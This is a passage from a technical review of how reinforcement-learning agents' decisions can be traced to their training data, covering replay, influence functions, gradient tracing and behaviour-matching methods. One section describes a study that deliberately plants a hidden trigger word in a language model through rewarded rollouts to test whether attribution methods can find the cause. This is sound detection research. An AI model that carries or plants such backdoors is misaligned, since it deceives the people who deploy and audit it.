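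The recording may show a different place, because the agent's table uses seven coarse measurements, such as speed and lane position, and different road situations can produce the same values.

### Testing 47 explanations

In the three stages where the edits mattered, the trained agent succeeded and an edited one failed in 143 cases. In 140 of them, the trained agent would have acted differently during the last ten decisions. Many of these cases involved the same state, so counting each combination of stage, state and failing agent once left 47 decisions to explain.

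The first test was whether removing the group, or only its penalties, would make the trained agent switch to the foil rather than to some third action. It did for 46 of the 47 decisions. Some group was bound to work, because editing all the bad experiences of the stage produces the failing agent, which chooses the foil by definition. The main finding is that the groups were small and local. Their median size was one, and a single step was enough for 25 decisions. In 29 of the 46 successful cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the foil, in the same state, that had ended badly.

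The second test checked specificity. Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere in the log, and the choice never changed. This rules out the possibility that any small deletion would change the choice, but the test is easy to pass. They point out that the result is expected with a table, since each update directly changes only one value.

A more demanding control removed ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state. This changed the choice for 6 of the 26 decisions for which the log had such experiences, so in those cases the bad experiences were not the only ones that mattered. Even this control probably favours the explanations, because ordinary experiences of an action often raise its value, and removing them makes the agent less likely to switch to it. A stricter control would also remove ordinary experiences of the action the agent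 actually chose. The agent may have gone left rather than straight because earlier left turns succeeded, and a search limited to bad experiences cannot find that reason.

The third test was whether the explained decision affected the drive. The failing agent drove up to that decision, and the trained agent then took over. The trained agent reached the goal in three of the nine valid cases. In the other six, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road. When the agent taking over instead used a table replayed without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine cases, with the same event and after the same number of steps as the original failing agent.

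The three rescues show that small groups of recorded steps can decide whether a drive succeeds. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, since three differences in the same direction would arise by chance one time in four in a two-sided test. The trained agent passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases, so the explanations mostly describe what it would do in states that another agent had reached.

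### Near ties

Many of the agent's choices on the full task were close. The median gap in value between its two best actions was 0.009 points, equivalent to less than a centimetre of progress. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) explain why frequent decisions narrow these gaps in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Each action lasts only a moment before the agent returns to its usual policy, so the differences between action values shrink roughly in proportion to the time between decisions.

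With gaps that small, removing almost any relevant step could change the choice. Irfan and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why their groups are small. Four of the 47 explained decisions were exact ties, which the program broke by action order. In five, the agent chose an action whose value no update had changed. The episode 435 case is much stronger, with a margin of 6.14 points.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, found a similar problem in text classifiers. They looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. One classifier wrongly judged a film review negative, and removing a single training review would have reversed the judgment. The two reviews had little in common except words such as "sex" and "drugs". Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set may indicate a fragile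 prediction, and note that several different sets may each be enough to flip it. A set of one example therefore shows that the decision was easy to change, but only the margin shows whether it was also nearly a tie.

### The experience the agent would have collected

The car collected much of its own experience during training, so it was not an offline agent. If it had not left the road in episode 435, it might have gone straight more often in later episodes, left the road then and learned the same lesson. Replay keeps the later episodes fixed, so it cannot show this or any change in when the teacher would have intervened.

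Rege's bandit example, in which replay and recollection give opposite answers, depends on this kind of self-correction. A learner tries the worse arm, wins nothing and turns to the better one. Under replay, the failure looks harmful, but a learner that gave it less weight would explore less efficiently and finish worse. Rege proves that, in such a bandit, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the rate is small and the learner keeps trying both arms. This offers little reassurance about D'BEAST, where the learning rate starts at 1 for every action.

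The difference may be small for some agents. *RL-IF* tested influence scores on two simulated robots by removing data, retraining and letting the altered agents collect new experience. The scores' correlations with the measured effects were 0.191 and 0.218 when they ignored the change in later experience, and 0.192 and 0.218 when they included it. But the test covered only two rounds of training, and an early change in driving could have much larger consequences over 1,200 episodes.

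### Replay with neural networks

D'BEAST's replay is exact only for a table with a limited set of states and actions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update to a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network in place of the table, typically changes the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states in Atari games. With such an agent, even a random deletion could easily change the decision under study, so the specificity test would be much harder to pass.

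Exact replay of a network's training is nevertheless possible. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) recorded the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates while training language models further on text, then repeated the training with some examples given zero weight. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every parameter matched that of a separate run with the same examples deleted. This match is guaranteed only on the same hardware and software, and only if the developers kept the necessary records from the beginning.

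This kind of replay is also slow. Deleting a random 5 per cent of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training (3,183 seconds), because the deletions began so early that nearly everything after them had to run again. A search like D'BEAST's would need a separate replay for every group it tried. Hiraoka and colleagues consider that even leaving out one experience at a time takes too much computation in most cases, so they estimate the effects instead. Irfan and colleagues suggest using their exact results for tables to check such estimates.

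## Influence estimates tested against known causes

Retraining a neural network takes almost as long as training it the first time, so researchers who want to score thousands of recordings usually calculate influence estimates instead. An influence estimate approximates how the agent would change without some of its training data, and calculating it requires only the finished agent or a few versions saved during training. Researchers cannot tell from an estimate alone whether it is right. The best checks compare it with a known cause, which researchers can establish by retraining the agent or create by planting something in its data.

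### From a small change in weight to a removal

Influence functions have a long history in statistics. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss L over n examples, where the loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits example z. If we give z a small extra weight ε, the parameters shift slightly to a new minimum, where the slope is again zero:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

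The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. For any measurement f of the model, the estimated effect of the removal is

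f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

In an invented example, the model is a single number, the average of four recorded rewards (10, 10, 10 and −10), which is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last reward is 5 − (−10) = 15, so the formula predicts that removing this reward will raise the average by 15/4 = 3.75. The true rise is 5. The estimate is too small because the formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in the reward's weight to its complete removal. The error shrinks as the data grow, and with 100 rewards the estimate would be only 1 per cent too small.

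*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that applies the method to robots, lists three conditions for the formula: training has reached a minimum, the loss is twice differentiable, and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet all three, so practical versions approximate H, with no guarantee that the result is still informative.

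*Gradient tracing* avoids the Hessian. The best-known version, TracIn, follows f through training. Hu and colleagues derive it from a single update, which moves the parameters by −η times the sum of the gradients in the current batch of examples, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, f then changes by

−η Σᵢ ∇f(θ) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Each example contributes one term to the sum, and its score is the total of its terms over all the updates that used it. An example scores highly if its updates pushed the parameters in a direction that raised f.

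These scores divide credit for what happened during training, but they don't predict what would happen if a trajectory were removed. If a data set contains two identical trajectories, the one used first may cause most of the learning and receive most of the credit, even though the second would have had the same effect without it.

### Targets that depend on the model

Both derivations assume a fixed learning target. In Q-learning, the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) depends on the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, so it isn't fixed. The problem appears in the two-run data set, where the agent needs both the lava run and the goal run to prefer moving right at (1,1).

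Training raises the value of moving right at (1,1) from 0 to 0.8. In a table, this value is a single entry, and only the lava run contains a step that updates it. Gradient tracing therefore attributes the full increase to the lava run and none to the goal run. Yet if the goal run were left out of training, the value would end at −0.1. The goal run affects the value through the target used in that update, and the gradient of the loss does not include this effect.

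The influence function does worse, giving both runs a score of zero. After training, every recorded step matches its target exactly, so the step's gradient is zero regardless of what the step contributed. H also has no inverse, because no recording determines the values of up, down and left at (1,1). Adding a small constant to H makes it invertible but leaves the scores at zero.

With a neural network, the goal run would probably get some score, because all the values share the same weights. But that score would reflect how similar the gradients are, not the path through X. Many agents also calculate their targets with a second network that slowly follows the first, and the policy may be a third network that learns from the changing values. Hiraoka and colleagues point out that most influence methods need a twice-differentiable supervised loss, which these agents do not have.

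Influence is still defined for such agents and can be measured by retraining. For a tabular agent, exact replay also gives a reference for checking estimates. An estimate has to follow changes through the targets as well as the parameters.

### Recorded steps that sway a value estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, do follow changes through the targets, but for *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of what one policy did to estimate how much reward a different policy would earn. This is simpler than training an agent because the policy under evaluation stays fixed, so the targets contain no maximum that could switch from one action to another.

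In their main method, the value of an action in a state is an average over N similar recorded steps. Removing step j, which had reward rⱼ and next value q′ⱼ, changes that average q by exactly

(q − (rⱼ + γ q′ⱼ)) / (N − 1)

For the four rewards above, with no later value, this gives 15/3 = 5, the correct answer. If step j was the only similar step, the value drops to zero. The change then spreads to every state that leads to this one in the data, shrinking by the factor γ at each step. Gottesman and colleagues call this a ripple effect and calculate its total exactly. Applied to the two-run data set, the calculation would correctly give the goal run an effect of −0.9 on the value of moving right.

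A test of the method used a cancer simulator, where the true value of a treatment policy is known. In a data set with ample records, no single step shifted the estimate by more than 5 per cent, and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value. In a smaller data set, the method flagged a sequence that ended where the data held no similar continuation, and the estimate was off by 38 per cent. In a third, it flagged patients who had responded in unusual ways, and the estimate was off by 23 per cent.

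The same method found two faults in real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The 346 patient trajectories contained 6,863 steps, of which the method flagged six. One flagged step, which accounted for 29 per cent of the estimate, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless episode. In another flagged step, the doctor concluded that the recorded time of a treatment was wrong. After Gottesman and colleagues corrected the two records, neither step had a large influence.

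The calculation had already determined whether the influence scores were faithful, so the doctor only had to judge whether the recorded events were believable, which a medical expert can do.

Any method that removes one item at a time can miss problems in redundant data, so two similar steps with the same faulty reading might both go unnoticed.

Influence scores depend on the evaluation method as much as on the data. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy with three versions of importance sampling, the five most influential trajectories were different for each version. Rege therefore classes this work as a study of how sensitive an estimate is, not of what a trained agent learned from. The two questions are similar when the policy being evaluated is the agent's own.

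### Demonstrations behind a robot's failures

Influence functions are better suited to robots that learn by imitation. In *behaviour cloning*, the model learns to reproduce the action that a person took in each recorded state. These recorded actions are the targets, so they stay fixed when the model's predictions change. But behaviour cloning does not use rewards, and a demonstration that is easy to imitate may still lead to failure.

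Agia therefore connects demonstrations to results in two stages. The first estimates how much each recorded action raised the probability of an action that the trained robot took. The second adds up these estimates over a test run and multiplies the sum by 1 if the run succeeded or by −1 if it failed. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the robot's actions in successful runs more likely. In a failed run, every action lowers the scores of the demonstrations that made it more likely, even if the action had nothing to do with the failure. The scores therefore become reliable only over many runs. Agia used 100 runs in simulation and 25 on a real robot arm.

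In one experiment, Agia's team built the cause of failure into the demonstrations. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background and vertical pulls with another colour. In front of the white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of runs.

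The influence scores were highest for demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background. After retraining on the highest-scoring demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of runs. A competing method, which learns to distinguish the states in successful runs from those in failed ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the book on top. That book was present when the robot failed, but the robot needed the demonstrations that included it.

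In simulated tasks, plausibility was not a reliable guide to performance. Agia's selections had lower ratings than the demonstrations people had rated highest, but policies trained on those selections did as well or better.

Retraining is strong evidence that the selected groups were useful, but weaker evidence about individual demonstrations, because the method adds up their scores as if they did not interact. Some of the benefit may also not depend on the particular robot policy. In two tasks, demonstrations selected for a small policy also improved π0, a much larger model. Agia suggests that clumsy or fragile demonstrations are bad for almost any policy. If so, a method could pass the retraining test by finding generally bad demonstrations, without finding the ones that shaped a particular agent's behaviour.

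### Masks in place of retraining

Hiraoka and colleagues deal with value learning by changing the agent. They build its policy and its value function from 20 small networks each, and train a random selection of about half of these networks on each group of 5,000 experiences. To estimate how the agent would behave without a group, they use only the networks that were not trained on it. The groups are large because single experiences had almost no measurable effect.

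For a simulated humanoid robot, retraining without each group would take an estimated 462 days, compared with about one day for the paper's method.

The difficulty again comes from the targets. Suppose group A trains networks 1 to 10 and group B trains networks 6 to 15. When the agent learns from B, the target comes from networks 6 to 15 together, and networks 6 to 10 have also learned from A. Networks 11 to 15 therefore learn something from A indirectly, although the method counts them as unaffected. Hiraoka and colleagues' proof that this does not happen assumes that the networks selected for a group are influenced almost entirely by that group, but in the humanoid task each network learned from around 150 of the roughly 300 groups.

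They checked whether the networks that had learned from a group of experiences fitted it better than the other networks did, but they did not compare their estimates with actual retraining. For the value function, the networks that had learned from the group fitted it better for more than 90 per cent of experiences in all four tasks. For the policy, the figure was above 70 per cent in one task and above 80 or 90 per cent in the others. If some of the group's influence leaked into the other networks, the difference would be smaller but would seldom reverse, so the estimates could pass this test and still be far too low.

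In their second test, switching to the half without the most harmful group raised the average reward from about 1,000 to more than 3,000 in the two worst of ten training runs with a hopping robot. But this half was the best of as many as 125, one for each group, and some random halves would probably outperform a badly trained whole even if no group had been harmful. A comparison with equally many random halves, not tied to any group, would show how much of the gain came from leaving out the experience.

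Masks could also work with a fixed data set, where the agent's own data collection would not complicate the comparison. But they have to be in place before training starts, so the method cannot explain an agent already trained without them.

### Why online estimates stay local

Hu and colleagues studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. Their influence estimates cover only one round of collection and updating. A gradient can pass through the updates but not through the collection, because the agent's actions are sampled randomly.

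The effect of removing records is easy to test within a single training round. Records whose scores suggested that they lowered the agent's total reward were deleted, and the round was repeated from the same starting point. This usually produced a better agent, whereas deleting a similar number of random records mostly produced a worse one. In a small grid task, the harmful records tended to be those where the agent had misjudged whether an action was better than average.

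These tests concern total reward. For single actions, Hu and colleagues only describe which records receive the highest influence scores. As a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car, the top records at first showed slowing down in many different situations where it had seemed beneficial. Later, they came mostly from similar situations. The pattern is plausible, but without a test that removes those records and checks whether the action changes, it does not establish that they taught the driver to slow down. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

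Rege's analysis explains what a local score leaves out. The full effect of an experience on an agent that collects its own data has two parts:

full effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of each possible future) × (result of that future)

Replay measures only the first part, but when the data set is fixed, there is no other part. Two environments can give identical replay results and still respond differently to a changed agent.

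Researchers can recover the second part from records by giving more weight to recorded futures that the changed agent would have made more likely. This requires that the agent affects later data only through its actions, that researchers know the probability of each action, and that every future open to the changed agent had some chance of occurring originally. The method fails if the agent affects its data in some unknown way, for instance if engineers look at the current model before choosing its next tasks. Rege treats a local window as a compromise, in which later data respond to the change for a few rounds and then stay fixed.

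*RL-IF* estimates an experience's influence across rounds. It starts with the small shift in the parameters caused by removing the experience, then calculates how each later update enlarges, shrinks or changes the direction of that shift. Another term accounts for changes in the data the agent collects. In a moon-landing game, some experiences looked harmful within their own round but helped several rounds later.

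In the retraining test on two simulated robots, scores from *RL-IF* had correlations of about 0.2 with the measured effects. Gradient tracing reached only 0.06 and 0.14, and the 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero. Almost all of *RL-IF*'s improvement over gradient tracing came from following the later updates, which matter just as much for offline agents.

A correlation of 0.2 is still low, perhaps partly because of noise in retraining, but the scores were good enough for filtering. Agents that discarded the worst-scoring experiences needed 43 per cent fewer new recordings on average to match ordinary training. Filtering can work despite many wrong scores, as long as most of the thousands are right, so this result doesn't show that the scores are reliable enough for an explanation that names three particular experiences.

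### A hidden trigger

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested influence estimates against a cause planted during the online training of a language model. In the test, called BehaviorTrace, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learns to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT".

Ten ordinary training examples gave the model a weak version of this habit. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it over 1,000 steps. At each step the model wrote four responses, or *rollouts*, to each of four prompts. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus, about 9 per cent of the total, are the known cause that an attribution method should find. In three runs that differed only in random seed, the model ended training giving the planted answer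 to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of new test prompts.

Nautiyal tested the effect of the bonus rollouts by retraining without them. This lowered the share of planted answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. The test used an earlier version of the experiment in which the bonus lasted throughout training, so it supports the mechanism but does not confirm the exact set of rollouts used in the main test. In one run, the model still gave the planted answer 65 per cent of the time after the removal, presumably because of the ten initial examples.

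Each method ranked all the rollouts, and the main test counted how many of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus. The *size-only control* ranked rollouts by gradient size and used no information about the planted behaviour.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style estimate | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient tracing (TracIn) | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
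| Size-only control | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All three targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the size-only control beat them on two of the three seeds.

The training algorithm compares the rewards of the four responses to a prompt, and the gradient is zero if all four are the same. The bonus created differences in reward, which produced large gradients in the steps where it was given. In this test, all the rollouts in a step also shared one gradient, so the methods could find the steps in which the model was learning but could not tell which rollouts in them had received the bonus and taught it the trigger. Among the early steps with a non-zero gradient, between 43 and 47 per cent of rollouts had received the bonus, so picking rollouts at random from those steps could have beaten every method in the table.

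A baseline that used only the most recent rollouts scored zero because the cause occurred in the first fifth of training. A strictly local method would also miss a cause that early.

### Fluency, and verdicts that changed

Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs did not include the rollouts' text, so the models generated new responses at step 100. The task was to rank a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

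By then, 82 to 93 per cent of responses contained the word, and the model gave a low probability to responses without it. Ranking responses by the probability the model gave them, a measure of *fluency*, worked at least as well as any gradient method. On seed 2, fluency was right for 72 per cent of pairs, compared with 67 per cent for gradient direction.

Nautiyal then removed the effect of fluency statistically. The next table gives the share of pairs that each measure ranked correctly, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

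| Seed | Gradient direction | Direction, new sample of responses | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.45 | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| 1 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.53 | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) |
| 2 | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | – | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |

With seed 1, direction appeared to identify the behaviour and size did not, but with seed 0 the reverse was true. On a new sample of responses from the same seed-1 model, direction's performance was compatible with guessing. The confidence intervals did not capture this change because they cover only variation within a single sample. No seed met the standard Nautiyal had set in advance, which required direction to do clearly better than both guessing and size.

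This second test is also less a test of causes than the first, because the model was never trained on the new responses and they cannot have influenced it. A method passes by identifying responses that contain the behaviour, which a plain text search would do perfectly.

For all three seeds, the gradient for the trigger word alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. With a target that put the word at the start of an artificial reply, the similarity was near or below zero. In a full response, the rest of the text outweighs the few pieces that make up the trigger. Nautiyal considers scoring short passages promising but not yet proven, since the experiment used only one invented word.

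An earlier version of the experiment failed because, to save memory, it kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient. None of these belonged to the trigger word, so the resulting scores could not have identified the known cause.

### Which lessons apply to fixed data

The size-only control matters as much offline. In value learning, a step's gradient grows with the agent's prediction error, so a fall into lava or a crash may rank highly for every decision. If the same few trajectories with such events rank highly throughout, researchers should check whether a ranking by prediction error would have chosen them too. They also need to use several seeds and confirm that a compressed gradient still covers the parameters that matter.

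The large gradients in BehaviorTrace come from how that algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, so their specific source does not carry over to offline reinforcement learning. Fluency is also particular to models that generate their own training text, although something similar could happen offline. A trained agent usually assigns the highest probability to the actions it would take itself, so a score that follows this probability would favour trajectories that resemble its own behaviour.

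In offline reinforcement learning, the original trajectories are still available, so researchers don't have to generate substitutes and can run retraining checks on the exact data set used in the test.

However, the planted cause should not resemble the behaviour. "QZXBT" appeared both in the rollouts that taught the habit and in the habit itself, so a method could find many of those rollouts by resemblance alone. A harder test would plant something like the goal run, which never visits (1,1) but makes moving right there worthwhile. It would also include trajectories that move right at (1,1) but have no effect on the agent. Gradient tracing on a table would give the goal run a score of zero.

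## Explanations that match or rank behaviour

A method could do well on Nautiyal's test through resemblance alone, and some explanation methods are designed to rely on resemblance. They either sort behaviour into recognisable patterns and match an action to one of them, or rank runs and show the most important ones. Most of these methods don't change the training data, so they cannot test which data the agent learned from.

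In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) sort explanation methods by the question each answers. A matching method answers "what behavior is this action part of?" A summary shows which moments reveal most about an agent's abilities and what the agent does in them. They point out that neither explains why a behaviour occurred.

### From recorded steps to behaviours

A single run of Seaquest may show the submarine diving, shooting and surfacing for oxygen, so an explanation that cites the whole run doesn't identify which of these behaviours an action belongs to. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the recordings into shorter stretches of recurring behaviour, using the recorded states and actions but no rewards.

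It first turns short sequences into discrete *codes*. A neural network converts the states and actions into vectors, and the program replaces each vector z with the nearest entry in a learned codebook e₁, e₂, and so on:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

The code is the number k. A second network has to reconstruct the sequence from its codes, so training favours codes that preserve what happened. The codebook had 16 entries for a grid task with two goals and lava, and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah.

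The program then builds a graph in which each code is a point. Two codes should have a strong link if one often follows the other and their codebook entries are close together. *Spectral clustering* divides the graph into groups of codes with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Each group counts as one behaviour.

Finally, a separate imitation model learns from the recorded steps of each behaviour. To explain an action a in state s, the program finds the behaviour b whose model predicts the action best. For discrete actions, the best match is

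b* = argmin_b [ −log π_b(a | s) ]

where π_b(a | s) is the probability that the model for behaviour b gives to the action. This is the cross-entropy for a single observed action, and minimizing it means choosing the model that gives the action the highest probability. For continuous actions, such as HalfCheetah's torques, each model predicts an action μ_b(s), and the best match has the smallest squared error:

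b* = argmin_b ‖a − μ_b(s)‖²

The method found 12 behaviours on the grid and 10 in each of the other tasks. Some of the labels are specific, such as "running on hind legs" and "filling oxygen", but three of the ten Seaquest behaviours are labelled "exploration variety". Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration groups to recordings from agents that were still exploring. On the grid, the method divided 16 codes into 12 groups, so at least eight groups contain only one code. Most of those behaviours therefore came straight from the codebook, and the graph contributed little to them.

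### Choices that favour readable behaviours

The parameter λ sets how much the link between two codes depends on how often one follows the other and how much on how far apart they are. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Rishav and colleagues write that other values of λ might also give clusters that show some behaviour, but that they tuned it to make the clusters interpretable to people. They chose 0.4 for the grid, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for HalfCheetah. This tuning is reasonable for a method meant to produce readable summaries, but it means that the clusters' readability is not evidence that the agent learned in terms of them.

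The weight printed in that version also seems to contain an error. It combines the transition probability with the distance itself, so codes that are farther apart appear more similar. Suppose the two terms count equally. Codes A and B are 0.1 apart, and B follows A 90 per cent of the time. Codes C and D are 2 apart and never follow one another. Adding the distance gives A and B a weight of 0.5 and C and D a weight of 1, so the clustering would tend to join the unrelated pair. Converting the distance d to a closeness first, for example e^(−d), changes the weights to 0.90 and 0.07. The text describes the similarity as based on "spatial proximity", so the program may well use a conversion like this, and the formula may only be a misprint.

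The same version describes the accuracy of the attributions as high but gives no figure. A reader would also need to know what counted as a correct attribution. If the correct answer is the group the clustering had already assigned to a recorded step, high accuracy means that the imitation models can recover the clustering. That is a useful check on the program, but it does not test whether the attributions identify what caused the agent's action.

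The later journal version reports tests in four environments, where the method outperformed trajectory-level methods on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. Preference and coherence are not evidence of what caused the agent's actions. The fidelity result would be evidence only if the score measured how the agent changed when its training data changed. A score for how well a behaviour predicts the agent's action would only measure the match between them again.

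### Why the best match may not be a cause

In the three-run data set, both the direct run and the lava run move right at (1,1). Suppose the method treats each run as a separate behaviour, and the imitation models give moving right a probability of 0.95 for the direct run and 0.90 for the lava run. The method then attributes the move to the direct run. But the difference in probability reflects only how closely two small models fit their recordings, and the agent learns the same values without the direct run.

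The goal run has almost no chance of being the best match, because it never visits (1,1) and its imitation model therefore has no data for that cell. In the original two-run data set, only the lava run visits (1,1), so the method would attribute the move right to "falling into lava". A reader would probably conclude that the agent was heading for the lava, when it was heading for the goal.

Leaving out rewards makes this problem worse. Suppose someone swaps the rewards in the two-run data set, so that lava gives +1 and the goal −1. The best value at X is still 1, and the retrained agent still moves right from (1,1), but it then continues into the lava. The recorded states and actions have not changed, so the method gives the same explanation for the agent that goes to the goal and the one that goes into the lava.

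Squared error can also match an action to a behaviour that never included it. If the recordings of behaviour A contain torques of +1 and −1 equally often in some state, its model predicts their average, 0. If behaviour B always uses 0.6 in that state, its model predicts 0.6. An observed torque of +1 has a squared error of 1 under A and 0.16 under B, so the method chooses B, although only A contains that torque.

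Matching is better evidence of where a recorded run came from than of how the run affected an agent trained on it. Wang, Du and Hu (2026), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group runs by training imitation policies and assigning each run to the policy most likely to have generated it. Policies produce runs, so a run's probability under a policy is evidence of its origin. But recorded runs affect an offline agent through training, and the probability of an action under an imitation model does not measure that effect.

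One can still ask what causes a recurring behaviour. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. Each choice might be reasonable, so explaining one of them would miss the fault. They define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, such as its average probability of choosing that song across a fixed set of requests. One could then compare m for agents trained with and without some of the data. Rachum and colleagues propose applying Hu and colleagues' influence scores to such measures but have not implemented this.

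### Choosing moments to show

Many methods that rank runs build on an algorithm from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It produces a short summary of an agent by selecting states where the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For the agent trained on the two-run data set, the importance of (1,1) is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The importance of X is 1 − (−1) = 2, because one step from X leads to the goal and another to the lava. A summary with room for one moment would therefore show the agent at X.

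The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the highest-scoring states, each with the steps around it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five 40-state clips from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. Because the top clips can look alike, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

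Amir and Amir tested whether the summaries helped people choose the better of two agents. They trained three agents for different lengths of time, so they knew which one scored higher. With the summaries, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with the first clips of the agent's play. The first clips were most misleading when people compared the best and worst agents, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. These clips were genuine recordings of the agent but gave a poor picture of its overall ability.

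The experiment tested whether the method did what it was meant to do. Amir and Amir aim to describe which actions an agent will take in different states, and they distinguish this from explaining a particular action.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that relying on the agent's own values can hide its blind spots, because a poor agent may not rate a dangerous state as important. If the agent were trained without the lava run, its value for the step from X into the lava would stay at the starting value of zero. The importance of X would then fall from 2 to 1, although the lava is just as dangerous.

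The minimum in the formula is a further weakness for offline agents, because it often comes from an action the data do not cover. If untried actions in the two-run data set start at −2 instead of zero, the importance of (1,1) rises from 0.8 to 2.8, even though the recordings and the chosen action stay the same. A high score may therefore reflect missing data more than a critical decision.

### Ranking whole runs

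Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend this measure from single states to whole runs. They multiply the gap in values by a second factor meant to show how close the agent is to its goal, then average the product over the run:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [ max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·) ] × | V(s) / V(s_final) |

Here |τ| is the number of steps in the run, V(s) is the value of state s, and s_final is the last state. From the highest-ranked runs, they select the one with the best outcome. At each state in that run, they force the agent to take a different action and then let it continue with its usual policy. They count worse outcomes from these alternatives as an explanation of why the agent took its original path.

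The runs used to test the ranking came from throughout training and included both good and bad ones. In a moon-landing task, the five highest-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by the gap in values alone selected runs that earned 117 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the difference was small (68.8 steps against 70.0).

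The rewards were already recorded, so sorting the runs by total reward would have found the five with the highest average. The comparison shows that one importance score selects better runs than another, but not that users need an importance score to find good runs.

The goal factor is also reversed in Acrobot if the program applies it as printed. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the target, so without discounting, a state 60 steps from the end has a value of about −60 and a state one step from the end about −1. If the last state's value is −1, the factor is about 60 for the first of these states and about 1 for the second.

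In both tasks, the run chosen by the new score was better than all of its alternatives, while the run chosen by the older score was worse than some of its alternatives. Selecting for a good outcome makes the new score's result more likely, because a nearly optimal run leaves little room for improvement. The forced actions provide causal evidence about the consequences of an action, but not about what made the agent choose it. An agent that moved right at (1,1) only because its program broke a tie that way could pass the same test.

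Clifford and colleagues found less to explain in runs from a fully trained agent, because most were almost equally good.

### Training copies of an expert

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) does retrain, but on runs that the finished agent generated. Its agents balance two objectives, such as speed and energy saving, according to weights that the user sets. For each setting of the weights, the expert agent produces 25 runs, with 5 per cent of its actions chosen at random. The method cuts these runs into 20-step pieces and clusters them. It then trains one copy of the expert on all the pieces and further copies on all but one cluster each.

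For each objective i, Δᵢ is the fall in return after a cluster's removal, as a share of the full copy's return. With weights w₁ and w₂, the score for the cluster's effect on the trade-off is

| w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂ |

The printed formula has Δ₁ in both places, but the results show that the second should be Δ₂. The score is high when removal helps one objective and harms the other. The copies gave these results in HalfCheetah with equal weights.

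| Training data for the copy | Return for speed | Return for energy saving | Printed score | Score with the weights applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces | 1,781 | 2,129 | – | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 0.488 | 0.244 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 0.297 | 0.149 |
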